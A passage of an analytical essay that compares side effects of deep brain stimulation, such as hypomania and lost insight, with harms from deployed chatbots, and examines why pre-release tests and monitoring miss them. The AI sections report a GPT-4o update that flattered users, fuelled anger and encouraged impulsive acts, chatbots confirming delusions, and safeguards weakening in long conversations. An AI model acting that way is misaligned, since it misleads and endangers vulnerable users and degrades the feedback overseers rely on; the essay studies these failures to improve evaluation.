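Kahn and colleagues warn that patients may "chase" the early good feeling. Their psychiatrist now raises the amplitude very gradually and tests higher values only when lower ones produce no evident response. Some disappointment in the second week is also likely even if the current has the same effect as it did in the clinic, because the best result from 48 brief, noisy tests is partly due to luck.

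More energy and a better mood are also early signs of hypomania, an abnormally elevated, energetic or irritable state that is milder than mania. Hypomania is the most common psychiatric side effect, so a psychiatrist looking for a better mood could mistake it for improvement.

### How often stimulation causes hypomania

The largest recent collection of figures comes from Thavarajasingam, Vishnu K. and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*. They reviewed 41 studies with 589 patients and found that transient hypomania was the most common side effect of stimulation. Their literature search dates from June 2022, so the review says little about newer devices. Six of the larger studies that they tabulated give an idea of the spread:

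| Patients | Brain target | Hypomania | Related changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Internal capsule | 27 (39%) | Restlessness in 22 |
| 24 | Internal capsule and a neighbouring nucleus | 4 (17%) | Disinhibition in 12 |
| 20 | Internal capsule and nucleus accumbens | 1 (5%) | Disinhibition in 3 |
| 19 | Subthalamic nucleus | 3 (16%) | Impulsivity and disinhibition in 9 |
| 16 | Nucleus accumbens | 8 (50%) | Increased libido in 7 |
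| 16 | Subthalamic nucleus | 3 (19%) | Dyskinesia with impulsivity in 1 |

Disinhibition is a loss of normal restraint, for example in spending or sexual behaviour. Rates of hypomania range from 5% to 50%, probably in part because studies count it differently. In the study of 24 patients, researchers recorded hypomania in only four, but excessive talking in 10, hyperactivity in 10 and increased assertiveness in 12. Another team might have called several of these patients hypomanic.

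Six of the reviewed studies reported suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or deaths by suicide. The patients had severe illness that other treatments had not relieved, and in most cases the data could not establish whether stimulation had contributed.

Hypomania is also common during deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which is not intended to change mood. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, examined the first programming sessions of 70 patients in Taiwan, a month after surgery. During the session, 22 patients (31%) became hypomanic, all within a minute of stimulation. Several burst into laughter. One man invited the doctors to a meal and showed them his collection of ancient coins, and another displayed his stock trading records and demonstrated running upstairs. The hypomania disappeared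 soon after the clinicians switched off the current, while the improvement in movement lasted longer.

A contact that causes hypomania can still be used for long-term treatment. Among the 22 patients, 24 sides of the brain were affected, and on 13 of them clinicians chose the contact that had caused the hypomania. The later voltage on all 13 sides was higher than the voltage that had first caused it. The coin collector's contact, for example, caused hypomania at 0.5 volts and was eventually set to 3.3. The effect most likely fades as the brain adapts and clinicians raise the voltage slowly, although some patients may have stayed mildly elated without anyone objecting.

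### Current that reaches the limbic part of the target

The usual explanation for these mood effects is that current spreads into the limbic part of the subthalamic nucleus, which is involved in emotion and lies lower and nearer the middle of the brain than the part involved in movement. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* links hypomania in both Parkinson's disease and OCD to the lower contacts. It also describes experiments by Valerie Voon's group in which high-frequency stimulation through those contacts made Parkinson's patients seek more risk.

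The Taiwanese data only partly support this explanation. On the affected sides, the contacts that clinicians kept for treatment lay on average 1.16 millimetres above those that had caused hypomania, which fits. But of the 12 hypomania-causing contacts that Chen's team could locate precisely, only three lay at the border of the limbic part, and four did not touch the nucleus. These positions do not refute the explanation, because an electric field reaches beyond its contact, but a clinician looking at a scan would not have predicted most of the reactions.

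Recordings made during the operation were more informative. A slow brain rhythm of 4 to 7 hertz was strongest, on average, about 2 millimetres below the contact that caused hypomania. The two depths had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

*Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease Patients* reports on 14 patients before surgery and a year after it. Anxiety fell by 29%, while scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire rose by 9%, which was barely statistically significant. The paper attributes the psychiatric changes to the position of the lead, not to the total energy delivered.

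### Impulse control often improves after surgery

Neurologists group pathological gambling, hypersexuality, compulsive spending and binge eating as impulse-control disorders, and there are individual reports of such problems after DBS. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* retells the case of a 64-year-old man who, on the second day after the operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of stimulation, and a moderate dose of an antipsychotic controlled it. The same article mentions pathological gambling in Parkinson's patients with DBS. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists hypersexuality, mania, hypomania, depression and anxiety among the most common psychiatric disorders after subthalamic surgery.

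These reports do not show that surgery makes impulse-control disorders more common overall. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that most studies comparing patients before and after subthalamic surgery found that diagnosed impulse-control disorders had become less common. The randomised EARLYSTIM trial, in patients with early movement complications, likewise found that stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of medication, according to *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* on the Dutch medical news site Mednet.

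Much of the improvement in impulse control after surgery may come from reducing medication, since Parkinson's drugs can themselves cause gambling and hypersexuality. In the five patients described in *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, average scores for impulse-control problems fell from 13.8 to 6.4 after surgery, while their medication fell by 62%. To separate the effects of stimulation from those of reduced medication, researchers can compare the same patient with the device on and off. Scherrer and colleagues found that such experiments gave mixed results.

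DBS may therefore improve self-control on average while reducing it in a minority of patients. A clinic that tracked only its average score would see an improvement and could miss a patient who had started to gamble.

### Speech, walking and mood over the years

Speech problems can begin at the first programming session or years later. Koeglsperger and colleagues report slurred or strained speech in about 25% of patients with subthalamic stimulation, and several of the studies they reviewed linked it to higher voltage on the left side of the brain. Reprogramming can help, but the clinician first has to work out which tissue the current has reached. Strained speech suggests that it has reached the internal capsule, on the outer side of the nucleus, while other speech problems can come from stimulating fibre tracts on the inner side. Moving the current in the wrong direction could make the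 speech worse.

Clinicians can also easily miss a slow loss of speech. One patient interviewed by Healthtalk, in *Surgery for Parkinson's disease*, could no longer make himself heard in a conversation with even two other people, but a clinician talking to him alone in a quiet room might not have noticed. In the Regensburg group, one of the ten OCD patients reported stuttering after about six months of stimulation, long after the sessions in which most side effects had appeared.

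Walking and balance commonly get worse in the years after surgery, even while stimulation still controls tremor and stiffness. Parkinson's disease progresses with or without an implant, so some of this decline would have happened anyway. It is hard to tell how much, because walking responds slowly to changes in stimulation settings.

Improvements in mood can also fade. *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* cites a study of 33 patients whose mood and social functioning improved at first but returned to the starting level after three years. A one-year trial might have reported the early gain as lasting. The same article cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which mood and behaviour scores improved in ten, worsened in six and stayed the same in two.

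### Where the delay comes from

Hypomania often begins soon after stimulation, so longer observation alone is often not what patients need. The Taiwanese patients reacted within a minute. In one study that Thavarajasingam and colleagues reviewed, hypomania began within hours of stimulation in two or three of six patients, depending on the target, and adjusting the device ended it. Some cases do start late, as in another study where two of four patients had hypomanic episodes after several weeks. Still, much of the delay in noticing the side effect comes after it has begun.

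Provenza, Matteson and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Adaptive Neuromodulation to Treat Severe Intractable Mental Disorders*, list the steps between changing a setting and fixing the harm it causes. Hypomania has to start, someone has to recognise and report it, and the patient needs an appointment for reprogramming. They estimate that the whole process can take days, weeks or longer. Separating recognition from reporting gives four parts:

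detection delay = onset + recognition + reporting + correction

Two published cases show how much the last three can differ. In Regensburg, two patients became hypomanic in the hospital while the team was still adjusting their settings. They talked excessively, felt euphoric and behaved partly inappropriately. In Colorado, the fourth patient, a 48-year-old man, was living at home when the psychiatrist lengthened his pulses from 150 to 210 microseconds in week 28. At the same amplitude, this adds 40% to the charge in each pulse. He became markedly irritable and dysphoric (persistently unhappy and ill at ease).

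| Part of the delay | Hypomania on the ward in Regensburg | Dysphoria at home in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | During the adjustment period | After the change in week 28 |
| Recognition | Staff noticed quickly | He was probably the first to feel it |
| Reporting | Hardly needed, since staff were present | He or his family had to tell the clinic |
| Correction | Staff reduced or stopped the current after some hours | Olanzapine in week 32, and a return to 150 microseconds |
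| Total | Hours | Up to about four weeks |

In Regensburg the symptoms vanished as soon as the staff intervened. The Colorado patient also recovered, but he received both the drug and the shorter pulses, so either could have helped. The published account gives no date for the start of his dysphoria or for the return to the old pulse width, so four weeks is an upper estimate. That is roughly the interval between appointments. The Colorado clinic sees patients weekly for several weeks, then every other week for about six weeks, then monthly, then every three months.

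When appointments follow a fixed schedule and nobody calls between them, the side effects that appear soonest after a change in settings go uncorrected the longest. If the next appointment is three months after the change, a side effect that starts the same evening goes uncorrected for three months, while one that takes ten weeks to develop goes uncorrected for about three weeks. Appointments also become less frequent once the settings look right, when slow side effects are still developing.

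Responding to side effects sooner also carries a risk, because some pass without treatment. The second Colorado patient became hypomanic and slept badly after an increase in amplitude, but returned to normal within one or two days without intervention. If the clinic had reversed the change at once, he might have lost a useful setting. Some researchers hope that a device that reads brain signals could detect hypomania and lower the current automatically.

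### When the setting changes the patient's judgement

Side effects are hardest to recognise when stimulation affects the person who is supposed to report them. Most of the hypomanic patients in Taiwan had no insight into their state. Doctors and caregivers noticed that something was unusual, and only three of the 22 patients described an inner urge to act as they did. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* also warns that changes in behaviour may be subtle and that patients may be unaware of them, and it recommends asking someone who knows the patient well. Kahn and colleagues find it useful to have friends or relatives in the room during programming, partly because the psychiatrist can then watch an ordinary conversation.

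Relatives can also fail to recognise a change as a side effect. *He's Back so I'm Not Alone* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews in south-eastern Australia in which participants described both welcome and unwelcome changes in personality, but only some of them attributed the changes to the stimulation. Someone who attributes new behaviour to the disease, or to relief after a successful operation, has no reason to call the programming clinic.

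A hypomanic patient may also notice the change and want to keep it. He feels well, has more energy than he has had in years, and may be moving better too. If a clinician asks whether the setting suits him, he will sincerely say yes, but the setting may have altered his judgement.

Other patients can still recognise side effects as they happen, which lets the fifth Colorado patient manage his. He became irritable and hypomanic on the settings that worked best for his OCD. Passing current between two contacts on the same lead removed the irritability but helped the OCD less. He now uses the stronger settings most of the time and switches to the milder ones before driving and sleeping, because he knows he is prone to irritability at the wheel.

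OCD can distort the patient's judgement as well. A later Colorado patient felt compelled to turn the device on and off repeatedly in response to her obsessions. In one of the studies that Thavarajasingam and colleagues reviewed, a patient had the electrodes removed because of an obsession with the constant stimulation. Patients may also come to want the treatment stopped even after their OCD improves. A 20-year-old woman in Regensburg had a 90% reduction in her OCD score, but she became more depressed some weeks after going home and asked the team to stop the stimulation or remove the electrodes. The team found no clear link between the stimulation and her decline but switched the device off temporarily. Three months later she asked them to turn it on again.

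The most discussed case of this kind comes from the Netherlands. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who had received subthalamic stimulation for three years. He entered hospital in a manic state that a mood stabiliser did not relieve. His behaviour was chaotic and grandiose, he had run up serious debts, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent. Adjusting the stimulator returned his mood to normal and restored his insight, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

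No intermediate setting worked, so the man could live either in a nursing home, mentally well but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. After an ethical review, his doctors let him decide while he was off stimulation, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward and was legally committed there.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, recount that as the patient's disease progressed, the margin between too little stimulation for his movement and too much for his judgement steadily shrank. Over the years this therapeutic window closed and a setting that was once acceptable became harmful, so the case was not a simple programming mistake.

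Philosophers disagree about what his choice meant. Kraemer suggested that he may have preferred the stimulated state because he felt authentic in it and found life without stimulation alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this reading speculative because it rests on an interpretation of the case, not on anything the patient said. He may simply have chosen stimulation because the alternative was being confined to bed, which many people would accept a great deal to avoid.

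*No going back* uses the case to argue for reversible treatments. A person cannot easily give informed consent to something that will change who they are, because they don't know beforehand what the change will be like. The Dutch patient had lived in both states, and because his mania lifted when stimulation stopped, he could regain his competence and choose between them. Surgery that destroyed the same tissue would not have given him that choice. However, switching off the device reversed only his mental state, and he still had his debts.

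Leentjens and colleagues argued in 2017 that a change in personality is not wrong in itself, since people also change after a divorce or a bereavement. They proposed judging the change by whether the patient experiences it as disruptive or liberating. This test is reasonable for someone whose OCD has lifted but weak for mania, because a manic patient is likely to find the state liberating. The doctors in 2004 avoided this problem by asking the man for his decision while the stimulation was off. He had to spend time bedridden before he could decide, and the doctors still had no answer for what to do if he changed his mind while manic.

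## Harms from deployed models that tests miss

A manic patient will probably tell his clinician that his stimulator setting suits him. In April 2025 OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT. The company had started using users' ratings in training, users tended to like agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered them. OpenAI noticed within days, but harms that build up over weeks of conversation have taken far longer to surface, and it is harder to tell what the chatbot contributed to them.

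### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the episode. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, this model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI updates a model through post-training. In one stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable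 answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a modest change of weight can do this. Suppose training combines two scores, one for quality and one for how much users like an answer:

total = (1 − w) × quality + w × liking

A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for liking, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If liking has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69 at w = 0.3, and the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68 at w = 0.4. Once w exceeds one-third, training favours flattery, although nobody asked for it.

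Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks.

| Check | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talked to the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No result that blocked the launch |
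| User comparison | A small number of users received the new model | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user comparison could not make up for this because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and a model that has just learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them. A psychiatrist would make the same mistake by choosing a stimulation setting for its effect on the patient's mood in the clinic, then using that mood as proof that the choice was right.

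OpenAI had good numbers but a few uneasy testers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considered the biggest failure to be that the company trusted the numbers over its testers. That is clearly right in hindsight, but it is less clear that companies should generally side with uneasy testers, because OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

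The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for about five days.

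OpenAI said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, add sycophancy to its tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This partly matches the prediction that quick signs will mislead developers. However, the flattery was present from the first answers, so finding it did not require a longer trial, and a single test aimed at flattery would probably have been enough.

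### What a flattered user can report

The thumbs-up and the manic patient's yes are both sincere, and both come from someone whose opinion the setting itself has influenced. They differ a good deal in other respects.

Deep brain stimulation acts on the same brain that has to judge its effects, and most of the hypomanic patients in Taiwan had no insight into their state. Most people, however, can recognise flattery in a model's answer, and OpenAI saw the problem after only a weekend of user feedback and internal signals.

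A clinician hears one patient's account, can compare it with what the family says, and can decide to disregard it. The patient's praise leads to a higher current only if somebody decides to act on it. OpenAI, by contrast, fed the ratings into training in bulk, which changed the model that users had rated.

The Dutch doctors dealt with their patient's altered judgement by asking him to decide while the stimulator was off. A developer can similarly show the same answers to people who were not part of the conversation, or ask the user to rate them again some weeks later. OpenAI promised in its first statement to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But a late rating is useful only if the user has gained some distance from the conversation by then.

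The likeness is much closer for a small group of users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm that people connected with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Almost half of the reports described the chatbot as confirming the person's delusions. Grandiose delusions, such as a belief in one's own special importance, were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones. People who reported on someone else's behalf described a loss of insight more often than people who reported on themselves, probably because someone who is delusional is unlikely to recognise it. A thumbs-up from such a user should therefore not reassure the developer.

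These reports came from people who chose to submit them, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers who classified them also agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. It also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a text was and let it through, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

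A test with one question and one answer cannot find this kind of failure, because the failure depends on what came before. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites reviews that found single-message and single-session tests dominate research on AI support for mental health.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting levels, so the 50% could describe a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60%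 to 90%. The notes cover only acute danger of suicide, self-harm or violence.

Outside researchers have found slower changes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to vulnerable users. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions. In an exploratory comparison, it also probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. According to the article, averages from the first week can hide disengagement in the fourth. A clinic that saw patients only in the first week after switching on their stimulators would likewise miss later changes.

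Because conversations with people in crisis are hard to collect, and experimenting on those people would be dangerous, many researchers simulate the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tracked, turn by turn, conversations with simulated users who had different vulnerabilities. Worrying answers increased earlier and more steeply when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot or have an experience glorified. Some conversations stayed safe, some drifted into lasting risk, and others recovered after a bad start. A tester who stopped after a few turns would have passed some dangerous conversations and failed some that later improved.

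*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 days of a developing psychosis and had four evaluators assess the answers. The models followed four courses, each harmful in a different way. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language rose steadily in one group of simulated conversations and stayed level or fell slightly in the control group.

The weakness of these experiments is that the simulated user is usually another language model, and some of the deterioration may come from the way it plays the part. Two papers tried to reduce this problem by using real conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) built its tests from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* based its simulations on long chat histories donated by 22 users. This makes the simulations more realistic, but the people who supplied the conversations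 may not be typical of those who come to harm.

### Trials of emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is easier to study than psychosis, because researchers can ask large numbers of healthy volunteers about it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and its companion article, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), describe the best-known trial, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned participants to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

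*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes in the updated results. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on average, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) objects that a ChatGPT study with the same four outcomes had no group that did not use the chatbot, so changes in loneliness over the weeks might reflect a trend in the population.

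Other results point more clearly to an effect of the chatbot, though on milder outcomes. Shi (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, reviews a large study with OpenAI in which participants talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from people had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. A change in preference is not in itself a harm, and some participants may have had nobody good to turn to. Shi also argues that reliance often begins by accident, while someone is using a general chatbot for an ordinary task. If so, a regulator who watches only companion apps will miss many of the people affected.

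*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that closely resembles DBS titration. Researchers used activation steering to vary how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user, and measured distress at separation, self-disclosure, reliance and the feeling of being understood. The effects depended on both the strength of the steering and the length of exposure, so a single conversation would not have shown the full effect of a given strength. The researchers also asked participants beforehand what they wanted from an ideal assistant, which provided a starting point for each person.

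Only *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a period that a DBS clinic would call long. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with artificial companions, and followed up about a year later. Of these users, 439 (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. The analysis corrected statistically for dropout, but no correction can show what happened to the other 743 users, who may have lost interest in the app or may have been the ones doing worst.

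Controlled studies provide little evidence that the average user is harmed within a month. They also provide little information about rare and serious harm. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 1,000 participants would include fewer than one such user on average.

### How many users show signs of distress

The 0.07% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column below applies the company's percentages to 500 million weekly users, the number it gave that spring.

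| Sign in a given week | Share of active users | Share of messages | Users per 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 750,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, the first row would then have represented about 630,000 people.

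These estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they do not separate people who were already ill from people who became ill while using a chatbot. The three groups also overlap, so adding their sizes would count some people more than once. OpenAI warned that the signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures considerably, and that it has to accept false alarms to detect enough real cases.

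The company also reported that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common across the three areas. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's answers as compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. Clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the desired behaviour is partly a matter of opinion. All these figures describe the model's answers and do not measure whether users were any better a month later.

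### What the states allege

Lawsuits have become one of the main ways the public hears about harm from chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to PBS, the state's attorney general told reporters that the company had ignored internal and external safety warnings.

Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers but filed separately in their own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. As examples of harm, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage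 them. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI confirms the flattery but describes it as a mistake, so the dispute over that point is largely about intention.

OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's response that it has built protections for children and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor measure of use by the few who spend hours. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the newer version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections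 did not work as intended.

Bernard and Hendrix also count four new private cases on the same day, after a dozen earlier ones from the same advocacy group. A California court is handling many of them together. In February, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. The state cases had only just begun in October, and their claims are still allegations. A state could conceivably win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving how often its chatbot made anyone ill.

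### The delay for flattery and for delusions

The four parts of detection delay, which the DBS cases showed to be very unequal, are just as unequal here.

| Part of the delay | Flattery after the April 2025 update | Delusions that grow in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first answers from the new model | Probably many messages, sometimes weeks |
| Recognition | Some testers before the release, OpenAI by the third day after it | Often a relative, since the user may lose insight |
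| Reporting | Ratings and complaints over one weekend | Relatives, journalists, researchers or lawyers, often much later |
| Correction | New system prompt on Sunday night, then a rollback of about 24 hours | New training and new safeguards, over weeks or months |
| Total | About five days | Months |

The correction entry in the last column uses OpenAI's own dates. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI described the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations, and it updated the model 38 days later, on 3 October. In August it was also still looking for a way to keep safeguards working across conversations, and it announced the safety summaries more than eight months later, on 14 May 2026.

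Flattery resembles the hypomania that staff on the Regensburg ward corrected within hours, while delusions resemble the side effects that began after the patient had gone home. The Colorado clinic could expect to see its irritable patient at the next appointment. A chatbot user has no such appointment, and if he withdraws from his family but keeps chatting, he looks to the company like a loyal customer.

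Each part of the delay calls for a different remedy. Longer trials shorten the wait for onset, but they don't help anyone recognize the harm if only the user is watching. In April 2025 the delay began before the release, when testers noticed something and the company had no rule for acting on it.

### How many users a trial needs

A trial can miss a rare harm simply by being too small. If a harm affects a share p of users, and one user's outcome does not depend on another's, the chance that none of n users shows it is

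(1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

n is about 4,300 for the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 2,000 for the 0.15% in the other two groups, and about 30,000 for a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

The same formula works in reverse. If no case appears among n users, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A clean trial with 1,000 users therefore leaves room for a harm that affects 0.3% of them, which would be 1.5 million people in a population of 500 million. DBS trials are far smaller. If a side effect did not appear in a trial with 15 patients, such as the one that compared pulse widths, it could still affect up to about 18% of patients. (For such small numbers the shortcut 3/n is a little too high, at 20%.)

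These numbers assume that the harm has time to appear and that somebody recognises it. Let F be the share of eventual cases that begin before the trial ends, and r the share of those that the observers recognise. The number of users needed is then roughly

n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × F × r)

If only a tenth of the cases begin within the trial, it needs about 43,000 users instead of 4,300. If the observers also miss half of those cases, it needs about 86,000. If no case begins before the trial ends, no number of users is enough, so a two-day comparison with ten million people cannot detect a harm that takes three weeks to appear.

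A single case also doesn't show that the model caused it, since some users would have become ill anyway. To test that, a developer has to compare two groups of users. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania with the old model and 0.14% do with a new one. By the standard formula, the developer would need about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new model raised the share by only a quarter, the developer would need about 400,000 in each.

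No DBS centre could recruit 400,000 patients for a trial, but that is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A large AI company could therefore enrol enough people easily, but would have much more difficulty keeping the groups on different models for long enough and finding a reliable sign of harm.

### How companies watch a model after release

One way developers catch problems that their tests missed is to release a model in stages. In July 2026 OpenAI described giving staff limited access to a model that works on its own for very long periods. When the company saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured, it suspended access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Staged release resembles raising the amplitude in small steps while the patient is still in the clinic, and it has a similar weakness, because the early users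 are few and the period is short.

Another is to keep testing against what happens in use. OpenAI now estimates how often the model's answers in real traffic fall short. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. By February 2026 it was simulating extended conversations about mental health.

Incident reporting is better established in medicine than in AI. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point to the American database of adverse events after vaccination, which helped reveal inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccines. The authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to use such findings from deployed systems to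 update their tests. They also cite a survey which found that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

AI has incident lists too, but so far they are mostly collections of public cases. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, quote the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Use of AI and press attention grew over the same years, so the rise does not show that individual conversations became more dangerous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes a more useful measure, which is the yearly share of American users' conversations seeking support over self-harm in which the AI encourages it or fails to discourage it. Calculating that share requires the total number of such conversations, which only the companies have.

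Many organisations do not monitor the AI systems they use. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half actively did so, including only 9% of small firms. Medical devices face stricter rules, yet *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which just 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after release.

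Existing monitoring looks mainly for emergencies. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, find that developers concentrate on acute harms, above all suicide and self-harm, because these are visible and carry legal risk. They consider systematic monitoring of users' psychological outcomes beyond such crises rare, and propose a model from psychotherapy, in which a supervisor regularly reviews a therapist's work. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that by the time a crisis filter reacts, the chatbot may already have deepened the user's reliance or displaced other support. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes controlled tests before release and studies of damage after it, with little in between. Its detectors search for risky patterns in a chatbot's behaviour across a conversation, but it concedes that other studies still have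 to establish which of those patterns lead to harm.

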